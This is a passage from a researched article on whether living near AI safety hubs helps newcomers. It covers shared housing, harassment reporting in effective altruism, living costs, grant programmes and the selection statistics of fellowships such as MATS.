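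Spencer Ericson, in another comment on Baik's guide, advises founders of group houses to write down who pays the landlord and who has to find a replacement when somebody leaves, including after the original lease ends. Otherwise, a founder who can no longer afford the house may remain responsible for it. Baik says that having some housemates from outside EA helps keep the conversation from being all about EA. A mixed house also probably includes someone with no connection to any housemate's boss.

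### Harassment and power

In February 2023, TIME published an investigation of sexual misconduct in effective altruism, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former members and people who lived among them. Seven women described experiences ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of the alleged abuse was in the Bay Area, but some was in three other states and overseas. TIME checked the accounts with others involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents from the time. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the jobs they might want.

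One woman said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to learn that she would be staying at his home, and that he made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. Someone in her position had to consider whether complaining would hurt her chances of getting the job.

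Another case concerned a San Francisco house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. It had no formal connection to the movement but regularly hosted its events. A man and a woman held the lease, collected the rent and managed who moved in and out. In late 2021, the man's ex-girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct. The female co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, told the other residents about the accusation and recommended that he step down. According to both women, the residents turned on the co-leader. They debated the accusation in a shared document, partly by estimating the probability that any given housemate had done something terrible. They then brought in a mediator, who both women felt doubted them. The mediator recommended that both leaders resign, but only the man did.

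He denied both allegations. He told TIME that the accusations came months after a messy breakup and that his co-leader was using them to control the house. The mediator said that TIME's sources had misrepresented her words and that she believed the women, but she admitted that she hadn't handled the cases perfectly. The San Francisco police confirmed that the women had filed two reports. These accounts don't settle the facts, but the house clearly had no good way to deal with the allegations. In an ordinary workplace, the women could have gone to a human resources department whose staff didn't live with them.

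Julia Wise, who oversaw community wellbeing at the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged to TIME that members had reported harassment, but questioned whether the movement caused it. She had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations, and asked how anyone could separate a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". That's a fair question, because nobody keeps a list of the movement's members, so there is no rate to compare with other groups of young professionals. But it doesn't address the women's argument that in this community the men involved often controlled careers as well. Wise had written in 2022 that she weighed possible harm to the accused against possible harm to others, and preferred to restrict people privately. This protects people who are falsely accused, but a newcomer looking for a room may not hear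 about accusations that are true.

One of TIME's sources later wrote *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*, which blames wider conditions in Silicon Valley, including personal ties to investors, the power gap between wealthy AI researchers and young women trying to enter the field, and house parties where nobody enforces rules.

It's difficult to tell how much the EA and rationalist communities have changed since then, because Wise's complaint figures predate the article. In the wider AI industry, the problem persists. In September 2026, the New York Times reported harassment cases and rape allegations connected with some of the hacker houses. At one of them, AGI House in Hillsborough, police had logged 37 incidents since 2022, at least 17 of them complaints about large parties and events. In one incident, a woman told police that a resident had pressured her to have sex and that she had climbed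 over a gate to escape. The house's manager said he wasn't aware of any police reports. A former resident said that living there had helped her career by introducing her to AI executives. People who avoid such parties to stay safe may also miss introductions like these.

### Does Berkeley narrow people's thinking?

Some people think the social scene also affects the research. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from the core of the community, though he didn't know whether the evidence bore this out. He had noticed that many people he had considered promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away. He also suspected that his gloom was partly ordinary discomfort at seeing a familiar scene become more professional.

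His doubt is justified. People who leave a city often change jobs, routines or projects at the same time, and those whose work got worse after leaving have less reason to mention it. But he also described how living in a hub could make someone's work worse. Influential people had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts that he thought were innocuous, apparently out of concern for reputation, and he felt that some plans, including slowing AI progress, were hard to discuss. Slowing AI progress seems to have become easier to discuss since then, as by 2026 people were openly debating it on a picnic blanket between two AI companies.

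Transformer makes a related argument about groupthink, citing Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributed the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability research to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to the topic kept reinventing existing methods. However, LessWrong and a few large funders could produce the same narrowness outside the hubs, since someone in Prague who reads the same posts and applies for the same grants may think much like someone in Berkeley.

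On the other side, Habryka suspected in 2020 that the rationalist community would basically not exist without its Berkeley hub, according to a second-hand account. The account's author doubted this in a footnote, since local groups elsewhere might have been stronger if Berkeley hadn't drawn their members away. A commenter thought San Francisco, New York, Boston and Seattle would have had communities anyway. The author still recommended staying in the Bay Area, despite personally disliking it more than most people do, because moving would put the existing community at risk.

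Habryka could be right both times, because a city can hold a community together and still be a poor place to work out an unpopular idea. This is a reason for someone to spend some time meeting people in Berkeley, then do some of the work elsewhere if their employer or grant allows it.

### How long $15,000 lasts

Rent also limits how long someone can look for work. Suppose a job-seeker has $15,000 in savings and no income, and spends $1,000 a month on everything except rent. The two San Francisco rents in the table are Anschell's figures divided by four. The rest are round numbers chosen for illustration, and anyone planning a move should replace them with real quotes.

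| Where | Monthly rent | Months $15,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, room in a newly let four-bedroom flat | $2,250 | 4.6 |
| San Francisco, room in a similar flat let in 2022 | $1,660 | 5.6 |
| Berkeley, room in a group house (assumed) | $1,500 | 6.0 |
| Berkeley, one-bedroom flat (assumed) | $2,400 | 4.4 |
| London, room in a shared house (assumed) | $1,300 | 6.5 |
| Cheaper city, room in a shared house (assumed) | $700 | 8.8 |

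On these numbers, a newcomer to Berkeley who chooses a group house over a flat can search for about a month and a half longer. A deposit of one month's rent would reduce the search time to 5.4 months in the group house and 3.7 in the flat, and the newcomer would get the deposit back only on leaving. If the real group-house rent were $250 higher or lower, the difference would change by about half a month.

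Savings still last almost three months longer in the cheaper city than in the Berkeley group house. To have the same overall chance of finding something before the money runs out, the person in Berkeley would need a monthly chance of success nearly 50% higher. Contacts could plausibly raise it that much for someone whose applications are already getting interviews. For a beginner who needs another six months of study, the cheaper city looks better.

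A short trip costs much less than a move. If someone keeps the $700 room at home, spends $500 on flights and pays for one month in a Berkeley group house, their money would last a little over seven and a half months in total, about a month less than if they had stayed home.

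## Does living near a hub help someone win a grant?

Several funders pay individuals to spend months studying, doing research or moving into AI safety work, and anyone can apply in writing. Living near a hub probably still helps, because the people who assess applications are short of time and rely on the word of people they trust. It's hard to say how much, since no funder appears to have published acceptance rates by region.

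### What happens to an application

Until September 2026, Coefficient Giving ran one of the best-known programmes for people changing career. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, applicants sent a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and academic transcripts. Staff considered applicants from any country and aimed to decide within six weeks, sometimes after a short video interview. References weren't required, but staff could show an application to outside advisers. Staff could learn little about someone's judgement from 500 words and a CV, so an adviser who happened to know the applicant could add a lot.

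Coefficient then handed the programme to BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022 as a training organisation and now also makes grants. The application for its *Career Transition Grants* takes about 45 minutes. Applicants describe their recent work, link to samples, set milestones and explain how their plan could help reduce catastrophic risks. Staff first check whether another programme would suit the request better. If the application is promising, they may read a work sample, ask a question, consult an expert or contact a reference, but only when doing so could affect the decision. They interview some applicants and usually decide in about two weeks. BlueDot has made 84 of these grants, averaging about $63,000.

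A reference therefore matters most to borderline applicants, since staff have no reason to call anyone about a clearly weak or clearly strong application. BlueDot Impact doesn't require previous contact for a career grant. But its *Rapid Grants*, which covers grants of up to $20,000, says applicants are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught a BlueDot course or are active in the AI safety community. People can take the courses online, so a newcomer doesn't have to live in a hub to get this advantage.

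The handover made location matter in a different way, because BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia. A researcher in Bangalore could have applied to Coefficient's programme in August 2026 but couldn't receive a BlueDot grant at home a month later. BlueDot could presumably pay them if they moved to London or anywhere else not on the list.

The other main source of money for individuals was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). In 2025, EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertised grants of $1,000 to $500,000, with an application form that took less than an hour.

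Most of the LTFF's managers made grants part-time and spent the rest of their time doing the kind of work they funded, such as research or running organisations. In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the fund's departing lead defends this arrangement, arguing that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop deep views about the field. The arrangement also meant that the managers worked alongside some potential applicants.

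EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. In *Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds promises that individuals will always be able to apply, but they may have to wait longer for a response. In its 2025 *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds advertised grants "usually granted within 21 days", while the new fund gives a response time of six to eight weeks and says it is currently slower than that.

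The table shows the main open applications for individuals, as Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed them on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a platform where people post proposals publicly and donors choose which to fund.

| Programme | Grant size | What applicants send | Stated decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | A 15-minute form | About 5 days |
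| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | A 45-minute form | About 2 weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | An online form | 6 to 8 weeks, slower in late 2026 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | Not published | A proposal of 1 to 3 pages and a CV | First reply within 21 days |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | A public proposal | Sometimes a few days |

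### Few grantmakers, many applications

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker now at the Astralis Foundation, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked on AI safety grants. The number has probably passed 60 since then. Coefficient alone has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has ten in its AI programme. There are still few grantmakers compared with the number of people asking for money.

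In the year to March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications, about 17 a week, according to its former chair's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. A newer scheme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 for its first round in 2026, which offered $1 million in grants. It began with three reviewers, or almost 200 applications per reviewer.

A reviewer with that many proposals can't investigate every stranger, and a few words from a trusted colleague may save hours of work. An earlier critic of EA Funds argued that it shouldn't appoint managers who lacked the time to vet people they didn't already know, and suggested judging proposals without the applicants' names. Removing names would be fairer to strangers, but managers could no longer use what they know about people they have worked with.

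At one point, EA Funds' managers scored applications, counting those that scored 2.0 or more as good but funding only those that reached 2.5, so some good applications narrowly missed funding. A recommendation could get such an application funded, and people who work in a shared office can probably get recommendations more easily, as with nominations for FAR.AI's grants.

The departing LTFF lead thinks it's harder to find people who notice and act on important things that others have overlooked than to find more reviewing time. If so, hiring more staff to read applications would help outsiders only if they were also willing to back unfamiliar people and ideas.

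Living near a hub can also help before someone applies. Someone at EA Funds once guessed, without figures, that at least 10% of successful applicants had been personally encouraged to apply. People in the field also hear which funders are currently paying for what. This was useful in 2026, when the LTFF closed in August and Coefficient's career programme moved in September, so anyone using an old list would have found two of the main routes shut. Manifund's regularly updated bulletin now gives everyone much of this information for free, but a friend who has won a grant can also give feedback on a draft application.

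### Most of the money doesn't come through open applications

By Manifund's figures, 13 funders expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in total in 2026. The six that take general applications account for about $142 million, or 8%. Coefficient, which accounts for more than half of the total, mostly finds grantees through its own research. Longview and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic also find most of their grantees themselves, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests.

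The 8% figure understates how open the field is. Coefficient still invites proposals for training programmes, groups and events, and accepts general applications for other field-building work. Most of the remaining money goes to organisations, often in grants of millions of dollars, and an individual who wants $30,000 to study interpretability is not competing for it. But someone founding a new group will eventually need money from these funders and has to become known to them. A founder in Berkeley or London is more likely to meet their staff.

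The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has an open application and lets about 40 people, called Speculators, each award $400,000 to $500,000 in quick grants at their own discretion. Winning a quick grant guarantees that SFF will consider the applicant in its next main round. More than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a quick grant, so an applicant usually has to convince at least one Speculator before the main round begins.

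### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget to spend as they see fit. Manifund has the best-documented programme. It argues in *Regranting in 2026* that many people have specialised knowledge or "personal contacts" that let them notice a few good opportunities. *Who we'd like as regrantors* says Manifund looks for people with "taste, dealflow, and hustle". Dealflow means the supply of promising projects a person hears about, so Manifund is openly choosing regrantors partly for their connections.

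Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists every grant with the regrantor's name and often the reasons for it. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle that started in spring 2025, 14 of them made 146 grants worth about $2 million.

The regrantors' explanations show how much they relied on people they knew. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, which studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, and wrote "I asked Forethought to apply". Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a team working on acausal interactions (roughly, how AI systems might take account of one another without communicating) after asking several people he trusted about the team. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed that Mangla's employer, the AI Futures Project, had been working with Lightcone on new projects. Few other funders explain their decisions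 in this much detail, so these examples don't show that regrantors rely on acquaintances more than other grantmakers do.

The 14 regrantors' home locations aren't public. Mangla, Ryan Kidd of MATS, Joel Becker of Anthropic and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research all work for organisations with offices in the Bay Area or London, but they may live elsewhere. Several of the 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, had earlier received Manifund grants, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*, so people who win grants can later influence who wins others.

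Even so, regranting has helped some people who started with very little. Neuronpedia, an interpretability research tool that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund that regrantors noticed, according to *Why self-fund your regranting*. Because proposals and donations are public, one supporter can bring in others. Evan Hubinger backed the first proposal from the research group Timaeus, and two more regrantors added money because of his endorsement. Someone funders don't know may therefore need to impress only one well-known person, and can do it in writing.

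### Where the recipients are

Manifund's list doesn't include locations, but some can be inferred from grant titles and descriptions. With Lightcone and Apart Research added, the table shows locations for 18 of the 146 grants.

| Location of grantee or project | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | $150,000 |
| Bay Area | 6 | $136,000 |
| Remote organisation (Apart Research) | 5 | $115,000 |
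| New Zealand | 2 | $5,000 |
| Germany | 1 | $5,000 |
| Los Angeles | 1 | $3,000 |
| China | 1 | $500 |
| Unknown | 128 | About $1.6 million |

The sample is too small and unrepresentative to estimate what share of grants goes to hubs. People are more likely to mention a location when it's unusual. For example, a conference in New Zealand has the country in its title, while a researcher in Berkeley doesn't mention Berkeley. So the hubs' true share is almost certainly higher than the table suggests.

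Both grants in the Sydney row went to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group, and both came from the regrantor Becker. He wrote that his view of the team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", one of whom he named. Lyptus got its money from 12,000 kilometres away because people Becker trusted already thought well of it. It seems that a group can have a good reputation among people far away, at least once there is work for them to judge.

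Another problem with counting recipients by location is that a grant can help someone move to a hub, as Coefficient's published examples of successful applicants show. Alexandra Souly, then a software engineer at Microsoft, used her grant for a master's degree at University College London. She then interned at CHAI in Berkeley and joined the AI Security Institute in London. Cecil Abungu, who now works with a programme that builds AI governance research in Africa, used his first grant to move from constitutional law into AI governance, and a second to support a doctorate at Cambridge. A list made today would put Souly in a hub, even though the grant helped her get there, so any useful count has to record where people lived when they applied.

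### Grants for visits and moves

Some funders pay for people to spend time near a hub. BlueDot's Rapid Grants cover travel and living costs, and BlueDot usually decides within about five days. The average grant is roughly $3,200, enough for the job-seeker's one-month trip to Berkeley. Someone without savings could therefore realistically make the free four-week visit to FAR.Labs, provided BlueDot agrees that being there matters for the work.

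Eight grants on Manifund's 2025 list clearly paid for people to attend or present at conferences. All eight came from Kidd, totaling about $10,500, and one paid $502 for a researcher to come from China to a conference on AI control. No grant title mentions relocation, though some of the larger career grants may have paid for it.

Bryce Cai, a start-up founder who wanted to do technical safety research, received a grant from Coefficient's programme that covered living expenses and a week-long visit to Constellation. He later interned at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and then got a full-time job there. He thinks his transition would have taken several months longer without the grant. Coefficient doesn't say whether the visit contributed to the internship, and it featured him because things went well.

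A larger grant can pay for a move, but it covers fewer months in a hub. A $20,000 career grant would last eight months in the Berkeley group house from the earlier example and almost twelve in the cheaper city. BlueDot agrees the amount with each person, so someone in Berkeley could ask for more. But a grantmaker with two equally good applicants might prefer the one who costs less.

Some funders favour or require applicants in particular places. In its call for AI safety and science projects, which closed in October 2026, the Foresight Institute strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The Mercor AI Safety Fund accepts only applicants based in the US or the UK, but GTR has no geographic focus. BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and runs an expenses-paid week there for people starting organisations, with up to $200,000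 for pitches it decides to back.

### Have written applications opened the door?

There's a good case that open applications have helped funders reach people they didn't already know. The LTFF funded 34 of 211 applications in 2020 (16%) and 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023 (30%). Some of the new grantees may have been friends of friends, but a small team of part-time managers is unlikely to have known them all. BlueDot has since made more than 1,300 Rapid Grants. The departing LTFF lead said a place where people could apply "without needing an introduction" was worth preserving, and the new fund expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for.

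However, open applications take time to review, and grantmakers go back to people they know when they receive too many. Only 33 of grantmaking.ai's 581 applications won money, and a small advantage matters a lot when under 6% succeed. Open programmes also start and end. The LTFF's public database shows only 20 grants for 2025, and its departing lead wrote that grants to individuals were among those that created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism. People who already know a grantmaker can ask what has replaced a closed programme.

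Both accounts fit the evidence, but they probably apply to grants of different sizes. For a few thousand dollars, a good application seems to be enough wherever the applicant lives, unless the funder can't pay people in that country. For a year's salary or a new organisation, a recommendation from someone the grantmaker trusts probably matters much more, and living in a hub is one of the easier ways to meet such a person.

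Funders could test this by using records they already have to publish the number of applications and grants by where applicants lived when they applied, and by whether anyone involved in the decision knew them. If half of the LTFF's 878 applicants had lived in hubs, a gap in acceptance rates of a little over six percentage points would have been unlikely to arise by chance. Such a gap wouldn't show whether hub applicants were better or just better known. To find out, a fund could have a second group of reviewers score the same proposals with names, employers and cities removed, then compare the rankings. The Transformative AI Fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, with grants broken down by size and cause area, and could add applicants' countries with little extra work.

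## How do fellowships that pay people to move connect them with mentors?

Residential fellowships bring participants to a hub to work in person for weeks or months, usually under a senior researcher, and most pay a stipend. By contrast, someone who wins a small grant to spend a month in Berkeley still has to find a mentor there. Residential fellowships are now the main organised way for a newcomer to get to a hub. The best known, MATS, has supported more than 630 researchers.

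Kairos supports university AI safety groups and runs SPAR, a part-time programme that matches people with mentors online. In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run a newer fellowship together, counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected them to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, about twice McAleese's estimate of the number of people working in the field. But some people do several fellowships in a row, and some programmes are short or remote, so the number of newcomers who spend months in a hub will be far below 2,000.

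### What the programmes offer

The table gives the latest advertised terms of five programmes. The terms for MATS come from its call for the winter 2027 cohort, those for Astra from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, and those for the Anthropic Fellows Program from Anthropic's advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts. UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* gave the same stipend in July, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* gives January 2027 as the expected start of the next cohort.

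| Programme | Place and length | Stipend | Housing | Compute | Remote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, January to April 2027 | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Covered, with meals and travel | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical work | Case by case |
| Astra Fellowship, September 2026 to February 2027 | Berkeley, or LISA for fellows based in the UK | $8,400 a month | Not among the listed benefits | Up to $15,000 a month | In rare cases |
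| Visiting Fellowship | Berkeley, 3 to 6 months | None | Covered, with meals and travel | Not among the listed benefits | No |
| Generator Residency, June to August 2026 | Berkeley, 11 weeks | $6,000 a month | Covered, with travel | Project budgets | Only in an optional extension |
| Anthropic Fellows | Berkeley or London, 4 months | $3,850 a week | Not among the listed benefits | About $15,000 a month | Within the US, UK or Canada |

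Astra pays $2,000 a month more than MATS, but its fellows apparently have to pay their own rent. An Astra fellow would have $6,900 a month left after renting the $1,500 group-house room from the earlier example, or $6,000 after renting the $2,400 flat. MATS pays $6,400, so the two programmes pay about the same after rent. MATS has raised its pay quickly, from $5,000 a month in its autumn 2026 cohort.

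Anthropic's stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, far more than the others even after rent. But fellows must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. MATS and Astra help with US visas. OpenAI (2026) has started a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

Whether a MATS fellow can work remotely depends mostly on the mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, many mentors are open to it, especially when a fellow has family or other obligations. MATS still strongly encourages fellows to come in person because it says much of the value comes from daily contact with other fellows and the AI safety community. Anthropic is more flexible about location, but only within its three countries. Anyone else who wants one of these mentors will probably have to move.

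The move can last much longer than 12 weeks. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. They can spend it in Berkeley, in London or remotely. MATS planned to run the extension of its autumn 2026 cohort mainly from London. It has also started a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with an ambitious agenda of their own.

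### How a fellow gets a mentor

MATS divides its places into tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and each track into streams led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants choose and rank streams, while mentors test or interview the applicants who interest them and rank the ones they would take. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide who gets an offer and from whom. It compares the process to applying to doctoral supervisors.

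Once the programme starts, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. An hour a week isn't close supervision, but a stranger who emailed the same researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind probably wouldn't get even one hour in total.

The Astra Fellowship puts fellows in closer contact with possible employers. Each empirical fellow has a host organisation, which proposes projects for the fellow and their mentor to choose from, and meets the mentor weekly. Constellation expects many fellows to join participating organisations. Five of the 11 empirical mentors listed for the cohort that began in January 2026 were from Redwood Research.

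The other half of Astra, on strategy and governance, gives fellows access to funders. Of its 34 listed mentors, 13 worked at Coefficient Giving. The list also included Thomas Larsen and Lauren Mangla, who have both given out grants as Manifund regrantors. Astra doesn't promise its fellows a grant, but a grantmaker who has worked with a fellow for five months already knows them, so the fellow doesn't have to introduce themselves in a 250-word statement.

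Constellation's Visiting Fellowship takes people already working in the field and doesn't assign them mentors. Constellation has described it as a way for people from outside the Bay Area to meet its community.

Constellation is involved in four of the five programmes in the table. It runs Astra and the Visiting Fellowship, runs the Generator Residency with Kairos, and manages applications and interviews for the Anthropic Fellows. This could help a strong candidate whom one programme turns down, if the staff remember them when the next one opens. It could also hurt someone who made a bad impression, though there is no evidence that Constellation's staff hold a rejection from one programme against an applicant to another.

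### Who gets into MATS

Most fellowships publish little about the people they reject. MATS is a partial exception because of *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 short statistical analyses. It names no author or publisher and isn't on MATS's main website, and MATS doesn't appear to have confirmed that the work is its own. It is probably internal MATS work, though, because it uses the application records of five cohorts and mentors' ratings of their fellows, makes recommendations for MATS's next selection round, and gives an account of the selection stages that matches the public one.

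Some of the analysis's written conclusions also contradict the tables beside them, so the figures below come from the tables. The analysis's notes contain the terms "debug mode" and "project memory", which suggests that someone wrote it with an AI coding assistant.

For the summer 2026 cohort, the part called *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has these counts:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
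|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, interview or other follow-up | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to the overview, about 600 people reached the mentors. That figure is probably for the Empirical track, the largest, in which 638 people did.

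MATS used language models for much of the early sorting. In the Empirical track, the models scored each applicant's research skills (50% of the total), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). MATS also adjusted the research score for relevance. Applicants whose experience directly matched their chosen streams kept the full score, those from a neighbouring field kept 85% of it, and those from a distant field kept 60%.

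This adjustment can matter a lot. If two applicants both score 80 out of 100 for research, but one has worked on interpretability and the other on fluid physics, the interpretability researcher gets 40 points towards the total and the physicist gets 24. To catch up, the physicist would have to score about 46 points higher on technical skills. The adjustment doesn't depend on where applicants live, so someone who has done interpretability work in Warsaw gets the full score. But it helps people who have already found a way into the field, which may be easier in Berkeley.

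The mentors then turned down most of the remaining applicants. About one in six got an offer, and another 63 went on a waiting list. MATS made offers to 6.4% of the people who chose the Empirical track but only 3.8% of those who chose Policy and Strategy, though many people chose several tracks and so count in more than one of these rates.

#### How much is luck

Application features explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Over three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted well who got into MATS but did not predict how mentors later rated them. MATS presumably turned away some people who would have done as well as some of those it accepted.

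Applicants' own accounts fit this. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how someone with no machine learning or AI safety experience got into the autumn 2026 cohort after rejections from Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of nine MATS streams. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful MATS application that took 22 hours, including 13 on questions for particular streams.

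That second applicant did get into SPAR, which accepted about 18% of applicants in the same season, but was first rejected from every project by mistake. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch, and the applicant sorted it out with Kairos. It's a small example of how much it can help to have a mentor who knows you, and in this case nobody had to be in the same city. The applicant advises applying to about five projects and not choosing only those with famous mentors.

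MATS doesn't hold earlier applications against anyone, and says it often accepts people who have applied several times. In the selection analysis, returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. Some will have improved in the meantime, and others were probably stronger to begin with, since people who came close have more reason to reapply.

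### Do references favour people near a hub?

MATS asks each applicant to name two referees and contacts them only if the application progresses. The selection analysis in *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* uses an AI labeller to sort the referees of the summer 2026 applicants into eight types and compares how often mentors ranked the applicants.

| Type of referee | Applicants with one | Ranked, with | Ranked, without |
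|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The largest difference by far between all applicants and those whom mentors ranked was in having a referee at an AI safety organisation. People with such a referee made up 11% of applicants and 26% of those ranked, a gap much too wide to be chance.

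Relying on references could favour people near a hub, because most AI safety organisations are in the Bay Area or London, and the easiest way to get a reference from one is to have worked, interned or shared an office with its staff. Mentors may also recognise the referee's name. If each of the 804 people at the mentor stage applied to four streams, about 100 mentors would have had some 3,200 applications to review. With that many applications, mentors have the same reason as grantmakers to rely on a colleague's word.

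However, the figures don't prove that location mattered. The analysis doesn't compare applicants by where they lived, and a referee in Berkeley may have supervised someone in Nairobi over video calls. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation have usually done some AI safety work, so mentors may have chosen them for that experience rather than for the reference.

The comparison is also a bit unfair to the other applicants, because the group without such a referee includes 412 people with no categorised reference. Many of them had probably dropped out before they had to give one, and mentors ranked only three of them. Excluding all 412 raises the comparison group's rate from 7.2% to 8.9%, which is still less than half of 19.6%.

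Among applicants who reached the empirical mentors, having a referee at an AI safety organisation was a weaker guide to who was ranked. For a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, guessing that the one with such a referee was ranked, and tossing a coin if both or neither had one, would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In earlier cohorts, these references also modestly predicted how mentors later rated their fellows, but other parts of the application already contained most of that information. A strong applicant without a contact is therefore at less of a disadvantage than the table suggests. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

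MATS also asked applicants about their past involvement in AI safety. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, taking part in more kinds of AI safety activity made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked an applicant, while being involved for longer helped slightly.

Agreeing with MATS about the risks mattered more. Applicants ordered a list of AI risks, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. An applicant can learn the field's usual view of the risks by reading, without living near Berkeley, though long conversations with people who hold it probably help. A test like this may also screen out people who have thought carefully and disagree.

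The evidence of a preference for contacts is clearer at Constellation. Its advert for Astra's empirical stream asks for at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from "the Constellation network when possible". The network includes universities and governments as well as Berkeley nonprofits, but someone who has eaten lunch at Constellation for a month can ask a person they met there for a reference, while an applicant in Jakarta may not know anyone in the network.

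A newcomer far from a hub can still get a reference from someone in the field. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual route for researchers as BlueDot's courses, then ARENA (a technical training programme), then SPAR, then MATS. BlueDot teaches online and SPAR's mentors supervise remotely, so someone applying to MATS may already have a referee who works at an AI safety organisation and has never met them in person.

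### Are there enough mentors?

Plenty of people have applied to be mentors at MATS, although the usual explanation for these acceptance rates is that the field has too few senior people to supervise all the beginners. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows between them, while MATS expected to have 80 places. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and 57 of them supervised 98 fellows.

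MATS is selective about mentors as well as fellows. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, it wanted to choose mentors based on which research directions experts from several parts of the field considered most valuable. Some of the people it turned down may not have been good supervisors, and others may have worked on topics the experts didn't rate highly. Those who volunteered to mentor also requested their ideal number of fellows, which may have been more than they could supervise well.

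Money probably limits the number of places too. A technical fellow in MATS's winter 2027 cohort can receive a $19,200 stipend and up to $48,000 in compute over three months. For 120 such fellows, that would be up to about $8 million, not counting housing, flights, meals, offices and staff. MATS is still expanding, and ran its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three cohorts a year. With about 120 fellows in each, it would take around 360 people a year.

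Mentors may be scarcer for some kinds of work. Many applicants want the same few well-known researchers, who can take only a few fellows no matter how many places MATS funds. An unknown applicant probably has better odds with a less famous mentor in the same area, who may also have more time.

The shortage becomes more serious after the fellowship. A mentor gives a fellow about an hour a week for three months, while an employer who hires a beginner has to supervise them for years. Organisations with few senior staff tend to look for people who can already work independently. Even if only 1,000 of the fellows expected in 2026 wanted a permanent job in the field, they would nearly equal the total number of people in McAleese's count. The organisations probably couldn't take them all without a lot more managers.

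### What became of the fellows

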